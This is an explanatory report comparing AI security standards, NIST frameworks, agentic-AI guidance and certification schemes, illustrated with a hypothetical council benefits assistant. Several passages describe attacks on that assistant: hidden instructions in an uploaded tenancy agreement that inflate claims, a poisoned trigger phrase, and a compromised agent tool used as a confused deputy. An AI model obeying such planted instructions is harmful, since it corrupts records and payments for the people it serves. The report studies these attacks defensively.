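The control overlays are closer to engineering guidance. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and can also modify them, add guidance and fill in their settings. The five proposed use cases are language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The council might need overlays for two of these, since its assistant answers questions and also updates records.

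In its outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) starts from its own catalogue of attacks on AI, matches the attacks to controls, notes which controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the selection to the use case. It assumes the organisation has already put in place the standard set of controls for a moderate-impact system. A small council that has never done so would have a lot of work to do before it reached the AI-specific part.

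The outline covers eleven controls in detail and lists nearly fifty more as candidates. It adds explanatory text to all eleven and proposes a setting for one, but marks no changes to the requirements themselves. For example, "least privilege" already means giving each user the minimum access they need. NIST explains that with AI this should extend to services, models and software agents, and suggests giving a training pipeline its own identity instead of a shared account. At this stage the overlay mainly interprets existing rules for AI systems. That may well be enough for many controls, and it spares organisations a second set of rules.

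NIST doesn't expect everyone to adopt an overlay whole, and an organisation may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to it. Once it adopts a control, though, an assessor can check it, and many organisations already have procedures for assessing SP 800-53 controls. They will have to wait for the text of the overlays. NIST had planned the first public drafts for the quarter ending in June 2026 and the whole series for 2027, "pending available resources".

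The finished document, which NIST numbers SP 800-218A, is called *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It adds AI material to NIST's existing *Secure Software Development Framework*. The framework has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice is divided into tasks. One AI addition is that secure code storage should also hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has copied the model, so a company that guards its source code but leaves the weights on an open server has not protected the model.

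Some ordinary software practices are hard to apply fully to AI models. A developer can track every change to source code, but a model's weights are final only after training, and it is hard to trace everything that went into them. Booth and colleagues therefore ask developers to apply secure practices as far as they can and to document the parts they couldn't cover. They describe the guide as a starting point and "not a checklist".

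Booth and colleagues wrote their guide for producers of models, producers of systems that use those models, and buyers. The council is in the last two groups, but the guide does not cover deployment and operation, where many of the council's problems begin. The council can still use the guide in its contract with the AI company. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that lists who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to having done it.

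The framework underlying the AI guide is also changing. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a draft in December 2025. Slides from NIST list two new practices, on continuous improvement and on reliable updates, and give 31 March 2026 as the target for the final text. In mid-April, NIST still listed version 1.1, which the AI guide builds on, as final.

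### What changes when the system can act

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with CISA and NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

One of its scenarios shows why agents need separate treatment. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts to handle purchasing, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses. Through the agent, the attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with little access manipulates a program that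 has a lot of it.

The European Standard already limits an AI system to the permissions it needs. ASD's ACSC and its partners add more specific recommendations. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done. The organisation should check an agent's authority at every request, because a permission that was right at start-up may be wrong an hour later. A person should approve any action that would do a lot of damage or be hard to reverse, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should not be able to write to the logs that record their actions.

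The agencies also want organisations to extend an agent's freedom in stages and withdraw it after failures. The council could start by letting the assistant only answer questions. It could then let the assistant draft changes to a record for a caseworker to approve, and later update minor details, such as phone numbers, without approval. If the assistant started acting incorrectly, the council would restore an earlier version and reduce its access.

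Their bluntest advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Organisations should also consider simplifying or dropping a task, which might be lower risk than giving it to an agent. EN 304 223 sets no such limit. A benefits claim contains payslips, and its outcome determines whether someone can pay the rent, so on a plain reading of this advice the council should not let its assistant change claims, however good its safeguards are.

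Few organisations are likely to follow that advice. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that agents are already used in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their guidance covers controls for high-impact actions, which a system confined to low-risk tasks would seldom take. They evidently expect some readers to go further than they recommend. The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which weakens human approval as a safeguard. A caseworker who has to approve 200 proposed changes in a morning is unlikely to check each one carefully.

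The five documents compare as follows:

| Document | Form | Written for | What a checker could test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, from ETSI | 72 provisions under 13 principles | Developers, operators, data custodians | Usually whether an activity took place, less often how well | European Standard since December 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile, from Megas and colleagues | Priorities attached to 106 existing outcomes | Any organisation that builds, uses or faces AI | Very little, since users may change the priorities | Preliminary draft; NIST planned a fuller one for 2026 |
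| Control overlays, from NIST | Controls selected and adapted from SP 800-53 | Organisations with a security programme, and AI developers | Each adopted control, often against a value the organisation sets | Outline for one of five use cases |
| SP 800-218A, from Booth and colleagues | AI additions to secure-development tasks | Producers of models and systems, and buyers | Whatever the parties write into their contract | Final since July 2024 |
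| Agentic AI guidance, from ASD's ACSC | Recommended practices | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Specific controls, such as separate credentials for each agent | Published May 2026, advisory |

### Five provisions applied to the benefits assistant

EN 304 223 doesn't list the evidence needed for each provision. ETSI leaves assessment to a companion specification, TS 104 216. But the wording of each provision gives a fair idea of what an assessor would want to see, and of what could go wrong at a council that fully complied with it.

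Suppose the council starts letting residents photograph their documents instead of uploading files. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires it to carry out threat modelling "when a new setting or configuration option is implemented or updated". An assessor would compare the council's list of changes with its threat model, checking for a revision from about the same date and a recorded decision on each threat. The council has these, and its staff considered dishonest residents and strangers with a stolen password, but they didn't think of a letting agent whose standard tenancy agreement contains a hidden instruction, which hundreds of honest residents then photograph and send in. The assessor can confirm that the council did the threat modelling, but would have to think of the letting agent independently to notice the gap.

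The supply chain provisions cover cases where the AI company won't disclose its training data, a problem the council can't solve by itself. Under 5.2.3-2, the council may use a poorly documented model if it can "justify their decision" in writing, and ETSI gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification. Related provisions require a risk assessment, mitigating controls, and an accessible copy of the paperwork for users. The council writes a memo showing that all three bidders refused to disclose their data, and it installs a filter that checks the assistant's answers for other people's personal details. That would probably satisfy an assessor. But if someone had poisoned the data so that a particular phrase made the model accept any document as genuine, neither the memo nor the filter would stop the attack, because a message confirming the claimant's income contains no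 one else's personal details.

Provision 5.2.5-2 requires operators to conduct "testing prior to the system being deployed", with support from the developer. An assessor would ask for a test plan, results that predate the launch, and some evidence that the developer helped. The provision doesn't require any particular result. If 40 of the council's 500 trial documents had caused the assistant to inflate a claim, the council would still have met the provision. A strict assessor could turn to the separate duty to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but that duty sets no acceptable failure rate. Even if the assistant had passed every test, it could still be vulnerable to attacks the trial didn't include, such as an instruction split between two letters that a resident uploads a month apart.

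Under 5.4.1-1, the AI company must supply security updates "where possible" and notify the council, which must pass the updates on to its users. This is easy to check from the company's dated notices and the council's dated installation records. Suppose the company promptly sends an update it has classed as minor, and the council installs it the same day. The update stops one kind of hidden instruction but changes how the model reads scanned text, so an older trick works again. A new round of security testing might have caught the problem, but ETSI only recommends one, and only for "major" updates.

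The gap between requirement and recommendation matters most in monitoring. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to "log system and user actions". If an assessor picked a claim at random, the council could trace it from the uploaded document to the changed record in a few minutes. Meanwhile, the letting agent's tenancy agreement has altered 60 claims over six weeks. Every change is in the logs, but nobody has read them because reading them is only recommended. Once somebody complains, the council can use the logs to find and correct all 60 claims more quickly, but logging did not prevent any of the changes.

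### Wording that leaves the decision to the organisation

Several of these gaps come from phrases that let the organisation decide how much is enough. Developers must put "proportionate protections" around training data or weights that could be confidential. Both parties should monitor a model's internal states "where this could better enable them to address security threats". Operators choose safeguards according to cost and "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", so two councils could find the same weakness, one could fix it and the other accept it, and both would conform. ETSI acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after organisations apply controls.

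There is a good case for open-ended wording in a standard, and the provision on threat modelling in EN 304 223 is some of the best evidence for it. The provision gives three examples of attacks specific to AI: data poisoning, and two ways of extracting information about the training data. It doesn't mention prompt injection, which is probably the council's biggest worry. With a closed list, the council could have ignored prompt injection and passed. Because the provision introduces its examples with "such as", it also covers prompt injection and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

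Megas and colleagues similarly declined to define "AI" so that the Profile would stay useful as the field changed. Organisations also differ in their resources. The same European Standard applies to a council with two engineers and to the company that trained the model, and a requirement to run a fixed number of trial attacks would be trivial for the company but unaffordable for the council. Detailed advice can go into guidance instead. ASD's ACSC and its partners, for example, name particular techniques for authenticating agents, and they can revise the list without a vote by national standards bodies.

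However, this argument justifies only some of the vague wording. A list of attacks, or a pass mark based on last year's attacks, goes out of date, but a rule that someone must read the logs every month or that developers must retest after any change to the model does not. ETSI could have made both rules requirements without predicting how the technology would develop. The case for leaving them optional has to rest on cost or on trust in the organisation's judgement, but the organisation saves money by doing less.

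SP 800-53 has a partial remedy. Some of its controls contain a blank that the organisation must fill in, which NIST calls an organisation-defined parameter. For vulnerability scanning, the blank is how often to scan. In the overlay outline, NIST suggests scanning when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and otherwise at intervals based on the organisation's own risk assessment. The council could treat ETSI's provisions the same way by writing down, before testing began, what share of hidden instructions it was prepared to let through and how often a named person would read the logs. An assessor could then find that the council had failed to meet its own limits, a finding that the standard's wording alone doesn't allow. The council might still choose lax limits, but an auditor or a resident could see them in writing and ask why it chose them.

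## How do security standards relate to responsible-AI frameworks?

Responsible-AI frameworks cover fairness, transparency, privacy and safety as well as security, which is usually a small part of them. Security standards such as EN 304 223 don't address whether a system treats people fairly. A benefits assistant, for example, could resist every attack and still treat some residents worse than others.

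### Security in the AI Risk Management Framework

One example is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which applies to every sector. Its working part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation itself, including its policies, training and lines of responsibility. The council would settle here which senior manager answers for the assistant.
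- Map covers the setting. The council would write down what the assistant is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, and then decide whether to build it at all.
- Measure covers testing, both before launch and regularly afterwards.
- Manage covers what the organisation does about the results, which may mean withdrawing the system.

An organisation can adopt some of the items under these functions and leave out others.

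The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) explains. A system should do its job correctly and dependably, avoid endangering people or property, and withstand attacks and other shocks. Its operators should be open about it and answer for what it does, and people should be able to understand how it reached an output and what the output means. The last two characteristics are privacy and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Doing the job correctly comes first because the other characteristics are worth little without it. For example, protecting the assistant from attackers won't make it trustworthy if it misreads payslips.

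NIST calls a system secure if it can keep its data confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. Its two-paragraph explanation refers readers to other NIST guidance for the details. Megas and colleagues likewise say that the AI RMF deals broadly with responsible use and that the Cybersecurity Framework is one of the tools for the security part.

Security has its own item in the Core, Measure 2.7, one of thirteen on evaluating trustworthy characteristics. An organisation meets it when it has "evaluated and documented" the system's security and resilience. As with ETSI's provision on testing, the council could meet Measure 2.7 with a bad result if it documented that result, and the same is true of Measure 2.11, on fairness. The item on safety is stricter because the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within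 its tolerance.

Sector regulators have produced similar lists. The US banking supervisor OCC (2026) has a framework for bank examiners in which cybersecurity is one of sixteen components, alongside privacy, testing, and documentation.

### Secure but unfair, fair but insecure

NIST names "highly secure but unfair systems" among the combinations to avoid. The Dutch tax administration ran something close to one. For years it used a model to score childcare benefit applications and pick out risky ones for checking, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021. The discrimination came from how the administration had set up the model, not from an attack, so better passwords or stricter access rules would have protected the model without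 making it fairer.

A system can also be fair but insecure. Suppose the council runs its assistant on 2,000 past claims and finds the same error rate, 3%, for every ethnic group and age band. This is a good fairness result, but the test doesn't measure whether the assistant follows hidden instructions, because the past claims contained none, and anyone who learns to insert them can still inflate a claim.

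Even a council that cares only about fairness has a reason to care about security, because the fairness result may also no longer hold after an attack. If the letting agent whose tenancy agreement altered 60 claims rents mainly to recent migrants, they will receive most of the repayment demands when the council discovers the overpayments.

### Certifying how an organisation governs AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the management-system standard that certification bodies use to audit organisations. An organisation must define which activities its management system covers, adopt an AI policy, assess risks, and assess how its AI could affect individuals and society. It must then compare its safeguards with a reference list of 38 controls and justify in writing any controls it leaves out. After that, it must carry out internal audits and management reviews and correct any problems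 found.

Security is one of the objectives the organisation may set, along with fairness, privacy, safety and others. A company with serious security needs would usually combine the standard with ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for managing information security.

At the council, an auditor might read the impact assessment, interview the manager responsible, and pick a recent change to the assistant to check whether staff followed the approval procedure. If they hadn't, the auditor would record a failure. But the auditor does not have to test the assistant with hidden instructions. The standard sets no maximum rate of errors or successful attacks, so an organisation can be certified for governing its model properly even if the model is poor. The certificate may also cover only part of the organisation, such as one product team.

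This is still useful, though it isn't evidence about the model. An organisation with a working management system is more likely to find out that its model is poor, and has somebody whose job is to respond.

### Australia, Singapore and the UK

Australia's national framework for the assurance of AI in government, which the federal, state and territory governments agreed in 2024, is based on eight ethics principles. Each agency assesses its planned use of AI against them. One principle is contestability, which means that people significantly affected by an AI system should have a way to challenge the outcome. No security standard covers this principle, which matters a great deal for a benefits assistant.

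The Australian list combines security and privacy in one principle, which is mostly about protecting data. A hidden instruction that leaks another resident's address clearly falls under it. One that raises the sender's own entitlement fits less well because no private data leaves the council, so an assessor might consider it under reliability or overlook it.

Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, comes closer to testing the system itself. It combines process checks on eleven principles with software that a company can run on its own model. The original software tests measure fairness, explainability and robustness (how well the model handles unusual or altered input). Security is one of the eleven principles, but a company demonstrates it through process checks, using evidence such as documents and records of what staff did. A company could therefore have a measured result for fairness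 but only documents and records for security, with both given equal prominence. Singapore has since developed separate guidance for testing applications built on language models, and it covers adversarial prompts.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance covers the firms that assess AI systems and sets no criteria for the systems themselves. The quality of these firms varies, and they often can't get the information they need from developers. The government planned a consortium to work on a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Security would be one of the things those assessors examine. The roadmap might eventually make it easier for the council to find a competent assessor, but it doesn't help the council decide whether the assistant is ready to launch.

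### What a crosswalk proves

An organisation that faces several of these documents will probably use a crosswalk, a table that maps items in one document to those in another. The main web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) lists a crosswalk among its companion resources, and in 2023 NIST and Singapore's media development authority mapped the AI RMF to AI Verify. With a crosswalk, a company can see which of its existing records it might reuse and where it has none.

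A mapping records someone's judgement that two pieces of text are related. Saxton (2026) is unusually open about this in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, which maps the framework's 72 items to a set of controls he wrote himself. He judged that his controls met 47 items directly and 25 partly, with high confidence for 62 items and medium for ten. He drafted the table with AI assistance on 9 November and reviewed it the next day. The mapping may well be sensible, but he could have completed it without examining any organisation or AI system, and the same is true of an official crosswalk.

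A single row in a crosswalk can leave out a lot. For example, one row would reasonably pair ETSI's provision on logs with Measure 2.4 in NIST's Core, which concerns monitoring a system in use.

| | EN 304 223, provision 5.4.2-1 | AI RMF, Measure 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation does | Logs system and user actions | Monitors the system's functionality and behaviour in production |
| Force | Requirement for any operator claiming conformity | Voluntary outcome |
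| Main use | Investigating incidents and repairing vulnerabilities | Noticing that the system has stopped working as intended |
| Evidence the council could show | Entries that trace a changed record back to an upload | A monthly report on a sample of answers that caseworkers have read |
| How the council could comply and still miss an attack | Nobody reads the logs | The sample happens to contain none of the altered claims |

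The council could have either kind of evidence without the other. ETSI's recommendation to analyse the logs brings the two documents closer together, but it is not a requirement.

Suppose a resident appeals against a decision. Her adviser wants to know what the assistant told her, which document it relied on, and whether a caseworker looked at it. A security log might show only that a service account changed the income field at 14:07, which is enough to start investigating an intrusion but nearly useless for the appeal. For accountability, the council would need a more detailed record, which NIST covers separately in Measure 2.8. To check for discrimination, it would also need to know which groups the claimants belong to, information that a security log doesn't need.

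A crosswalk is therefore reasonably useful for planning work, but it is a poor substitute for evidence. Before relying on a row, a buyer would want to check whether the record behind it satisfies the relevant provisions of both documents.

### Where the aims support each other

Much security work also serves other aims of responsible AI. If a council limits each caseworker to their assigned claims, a stolen password becomes less useful and residents' privacy is better protected. Records of where training data came from help developers trace data poisoning. NIST also recommends these records for transparency and accountability, because they may help explain which data contributed to a decision.

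Security standards and responsible-AI frameworks also both deal with responding to failures. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so "incident" can mean far more than a security breach. Handling these together makes practical sense for the council. When 60 claims turn out to be wrong, nobody knows at first whether an attacker or a faulty update caused the errors, and the same people have to stop the assistant and correct the records.

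### Where they conflict

Openness about a system can help attackers. The council might publish its system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, so that residents and researchers can see whether the rules treat anyone unfairly. If the prompt also describes how the assistant spots suspicious documents, a fraudster can use that description to write one the assistant won't flag.

Civil-society groups still have good reason to want more published, because outsiders can't question decisions they never hear about. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected when a NIST draft on AI documentation labelled governance "out of scope". It argued that governance decisions shape how a model behaves.

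Giving different readers different documents would resolve most of this conflict. NIST describes meaningful transparency as giving people information suited to their role. Residents could receive the assistant's purpose, its known weaknesses and its error rates by group, while an independent assessor could read the full prompt and the attack results under a confidentiality agreement. This depends on assessors getting access, which is one of the problems in the UK roadmap.

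Secrecy is also a weak defence by itself, because an attacker can upload a hundred documents and see how the assistant responds. The database setting that limits the assistant to the open case would work just as well if the council published it. If publishing a safeguard would defeat it, the council probably needs a stronger one as well.

Detailed logs conflict with data minimisation, the rule in data protection law that an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. For uploaded documents, the council can resolve this easily, because the tenancy agreement is already in the case file and the log can point to it instead of holding a copy. Conversations are harder, because a resident may tell the assistant that she needs rehousing because her partner is violent, and the log may be the only record of what she said. Deleting conversations after 30 days would protect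 her, but the letting agent's attack ran for six weeks, and by the time anyone noticed, the council would have lost the first twelve days. As a compromise, it could keep the bare record of actions for a year, delete the conversations sooner and let very few people read them, though this would hamper some investigations.

To test for fairness by comparing error rates between ethnic groups, the council has to know people's ethnicity. It must therefore collect sensitive data that it could otherwise do without, and protect it from theft. NIST also warns that techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy where data are sparse, with consequences for fairness.

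A security control can itself cause unfairness. Suppose the council adds a filter that holds back documents with unusual text, and the filter stops Polish payslips more often than English ones. Polish residents then wait longer for their money. The security team would see that the filter catches attacks, but would learn about the delay only if somebody compared waiting times.

NIST offers no formula for such cases. Measurement can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. That is reasonable advice, but it means two councils could follow the framework carefully and keep their logs for very different periods.

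### The instruction to revise the framework

The choice of values in the AI RMF became a political question on 23 July 2025, when the White House, in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The stated aims were to protect free speech and ensure that AI bought by the federal government reflects truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

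The instruction only loosely matches the framework's text. As CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* noted, the AI RMF doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The closest the NIST Core comes to climate change is Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and running models. The Core does mention diversity by name. The heading of Govern 3 prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and two items call for diverse teams.

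It is unclear how much the plan would change NIST's treatment of fairness. IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role* described the plan as removing references to bias and discrimination, but neither word is in the instruction. A narrow edit could delete the heading of Govern 3 and leave Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, unchanged. A broad edit could change much more, because NIST defines fairness as including "concerns for equality and equity".

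NIST has been slow to show which it will be. In February 2026 lobbyists expected a new version soon, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). In June NIST still described version 1.0 as "being revised", and Saxton was mapping that version as late as November. The Playbook, a companion with suggested actions, will be updated after the framework, according to a notice on NIST's *Measure*. Meanwhile NIST has kept building on the framework, with a concept note in April for a version tailored to critical infrastructure.

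Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the revision before a House subcommittee in January. He wanted NIST to concentrate on "advanced scientific metrology", the science of measurement, and said that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" its work, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). His argument has some merit, because companies and agencies will drop a voluntary framework if they come to see it as one party's programme. Measurement alone also can't settle how diverse a team should be.

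But the argument does not justify cutting fairness tests. An error rate broken down by group is about as measurable as anything in the framework, and easier to measure than security against attacks nobody has thought of yet. There is also a practical case for diverse teams, which NIST recommends partly because people with different backgrounds notice different risks. A caseworker who had once rented from a dishonest letting agent, for example, might have thought of the tenancy agreement.

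Civil-rights groups want NIST to go the other way. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined 17 other organisations in a comment on separate NIST guidance about benchmark tests for language models. The coalition asked NIST to explicitly require tests for disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait) and disparate impact (a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others), as described in National Fair Housing Alliance's *Civil Rights Standards Are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* (2026). It also asked for benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending. These benchmarks would make the required tests more workable, since a general language test can't reveal much about who gets a mortgage.

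Industry mostly wants the framework left alone. Axios reported that ten trade groups, including the American Bankers Association and TechNet, wrote to the commerce secretary praising it. Lobbyists feared that a broad rewrite would disrupt compliance programmes that companies had already paid for, and might prompt states to write their own frameworks. They are arguing for stability more than for fairness, and a narrow edit would probably satisfy them.

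The dispute has largely not involved security. According to CSET's summary, the same Action Plan promotes secure-by-design AI and calls for standards on responding to AI incidents. A revised framework will therefore probably keep its security item, whatever happens to the rest. Deleting words from the framework wouldn't change discrimination law, and a buyer who wants the current fairness items can specify version 1.0 in the contract.

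## Who checks conformity, and what does a certificate show?

A buyer who names a standard in a contract still has to find out whether the supplier follows it. Governments have written much of the guidance on AI security but mostly leave the checking to suppliers, customers, certification bodies and laboratories.

### Four ways to show conformity

Suppose the council asks the AI company to show that it conforms to EN 304 223. The easiest way is a self-declaration, in which the company works through the 72 provisions, concludes that it meets all the requirements, and publishes a statement. The company may well be right, since its engineers know the system's weak points better than an outside assessor would. But the council can't tell from the statement whether the company checked carefully or rushed through the form.

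A supplier attestation is also the company's own word, but it is made to a particular customer about particular practices, normally with a named manager's signature. If the attestation is part of the contract and is false, the council can claim for breach. The evidence is no better than in a self-declaration, but a manager whose signature could get the company sued will probably read more carefully before signing.

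Auditors from an accredited certification body read the records themselves, so they have a fair chance of noticing if nobody has opened the threat model since it was written.

A laboratory tests the product itself. It tests an electric plug by a published method, and another laboratory should get much the same result. There is no agreed method for choosing which hidden instructions to upload when testing the council's assistant, so two laboratories could get quite different results.

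The payment-card industry combines several of these routes. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes the arrangement for online shops. Every quarter, each shop fills in a questionnaire about itself and has an approved company scan its website remotely. Only the largest shops, with more than six million card transactions a year, always need an on-site audit too. This puts scarce auditors where most of the cards are, but leaves small shops with only a questionnaire and an automatic scan. EN 304 223 has no such tiers, so a buyer must decide how much checking to ask for.

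### Rules for the assessors

TS 104 216 is the companion document on assessing conformity with EN 304 223, but ETSI cites it only as guidance that is not required for conformance. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. For now, assessors have to devise their own methods, so two assessors could check very different things and both truthfully say they had assessed the council against EN 304 223.

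ETSI has paired a standard with a test document before, for internet-connected consumer products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, Germany's federal cybersecurity office believes the test document makes results comparable. That was probably easier to achieve for those products than it will be for AI, because a tester can check quite quickly whether a camera accepts an easily guessed password, but it is much harder to judge whether the protections around a training set are "proportionate".

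The rules for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, are further along. ISO (2025) published them in July 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006. They add to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for anyone who audits management systems. The IEC (2025) says they are meant to help certification bodies demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. Accreditation bodies can also use them as criteria for assessing certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, describes AI management certification as a new market that needs specific competence criteria for staff.

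ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, 19 months before ISO/IEC 42006 set AI-specific rules for the bodies that certify companies against it. Certificates issued in between aren't necessarily worse, but a buyer shown one could reasonably ask whether an accreditor has since checked the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006. The new rules apply to the auditors, so a company can still pass without anyone testing its model.

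### How to read a certificate

Imagine that the AI company replies to the council with a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Before filing it, the council would want to look at five things:

- Scope: which activities, products and offices the certificate covers. If it covers the company's consumer chatbot, it is not evidence about the model the council rents through a different service.
- Version: which edition of the standard the auditors used. This matters even more for EN 304 223, because a company that claims to follow "the ETSI requirements" could mean the specification of April 2025 or the standard of December 2025.
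- Date: when the audit took place. The auditors saw the company as it was then, and it may have replaced the model since.
- Sampling: how many records, sites and changes the auditors examined, and who picked them.
- Exclusions: which of the 38 reference controls the company left out. The council can ask for the written justification.

If the AI company's staff skipped the approval procedure for 5% of changes to the model, an auditor who picks ten changes at random has a 60% chance of seeing none of the unapproved ones (0.95^10). With 60 changes, the chance falls to about 5%, but the audit takes far longer and costs more. The calculation doesn't apply if the company picks the changes.

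In a notice at the front of EN 304 223, ETSI states that the standard is intended only for experienced professionals and does not recommend any products or vendors. ETSI also refuses liability for lost profits and "any other incidental or consequential damages". The phrase "no warranties" in the notice applies to software supplied within the document, not to systems that conform to it. In the British edition of CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), BSI similarly cautions that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

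Such notices are ordinary, and it would be odd for ETSI to vouch for companies it has not inspected. But if a conforming system leaks residents' payslips, the council is unlikely to get any compensation from ETSI and will have to rely on what the AI company promised in the contract.

### What the EU AI Act presumes

Conformity with a voluntary standard usually has only the legal force that a contract gives it. Harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal also carry the EU AI Act's presumption of conformity.

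If the maker of a high-risk system follows EN 18286, for example, its quality management is presumed to comply, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. A regulator with good enough evidence can still overturn the presumption. A maker that uses its own methods may comply just as well, but it has to demonstrate this itself.

The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A maker that meets a quality management standard gets no presumption that its model reads payslips correctly or resists hidden instructions, because accuracy and cybersecurity are separate requirements in the Act. The planned cybersecurity standard was still a draft last summer. EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but it gives a presumption under the Act only if the Commission cites it.

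Harmonised standards can also affect who checks conformity. Under the Act, the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. For certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, a maker generally needs an outside body to do the assessment unless it has fully applied harmonised standards, in which case it can do the assessment itself.

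None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed those for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. It postponed those for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers until 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A company that follows EN 18286 today is therefore presumed to meet a duty that won't apply for another year.

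The same amendment requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A firm that puts AI into a lift, for example, could then follow one set of standards instead of two. But these joint standards are harder to write than the ones the standards bodies have been late to deliver.

### What a pass is worth

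How much a certificate should raise the council's confidence depends on how many applicants deserved to pass and how often the audit passes those that didn't. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose 1,000 companies apply for a certificate and 600 of them meet the requirements. A stricter auditor and a laxer one both pass 95% of those 600, and differ only in how many of the other 400 they pass.

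| | Stricter audit, passes 40% of the rest | Laxer audit, passes 80% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that meet the requirements and pass | 570 | 570 |
| Companies that don't meet them and pass | 160 | 320 |
| Certificates issued | 730 | 890 |
| Share of certificate holders that meet the requirements | 78% | 64% |

Before seeing any certificate, the council could assume a 60% chance that an applicant met the requirements. A certificate from the stricter auditor raises that to 78%, which is useful, but one from the laxer auditor raises it only to 64%, which is of little use. A certificate is informative only if qualified companies are more likely to get one than unqualified companies are. If the audit passed 95% of both groups, the figure would stay at 60%.

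The council sees the same certificate in either case. To work out which column it is in, it would need to know how often the auditor passes companies that should fail. Auditors rarely publish that rate, partly because they don't know it.

The laxer auditor also issues 160 more certificates. If auditors charge for each certificate, it earns 22% more, probably for less work.

The share of certificate holders that meet the requirements also depends on who applies. Suppose reputable companies decide they don't need a certificate, and only 40% of applicants now meet the requirements. The stricter auditor, working as before, would issue 620 certificates, and 61% of the holders would meet the requirements. Economists call this adverse selection, where the companies with the most to gain from a certificate are disproportionately those that don't meet the requirements.

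### Trust seals that marked the wrong sites

There is evidence that this can happen. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a private body that charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that had the seal with sites that didn't. He took his measure of trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail that followed, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.)

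Edelman covered about half a million popular sites, of which 924 had the TRUSTe seal. SiteAdvisor's data showed 94.6% of the sites with the seal to be trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of those without it. A certified site was therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without the seal. The gap remained when he allowed for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

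TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. The 12% figure is a weak defence, since the laxer auditor in the table turns away 11%. The required changes are a better argument, because Edelman compared certified sites with other sites, not with the same sites before certification. The process could have improved sites that were still worse than average at the end.

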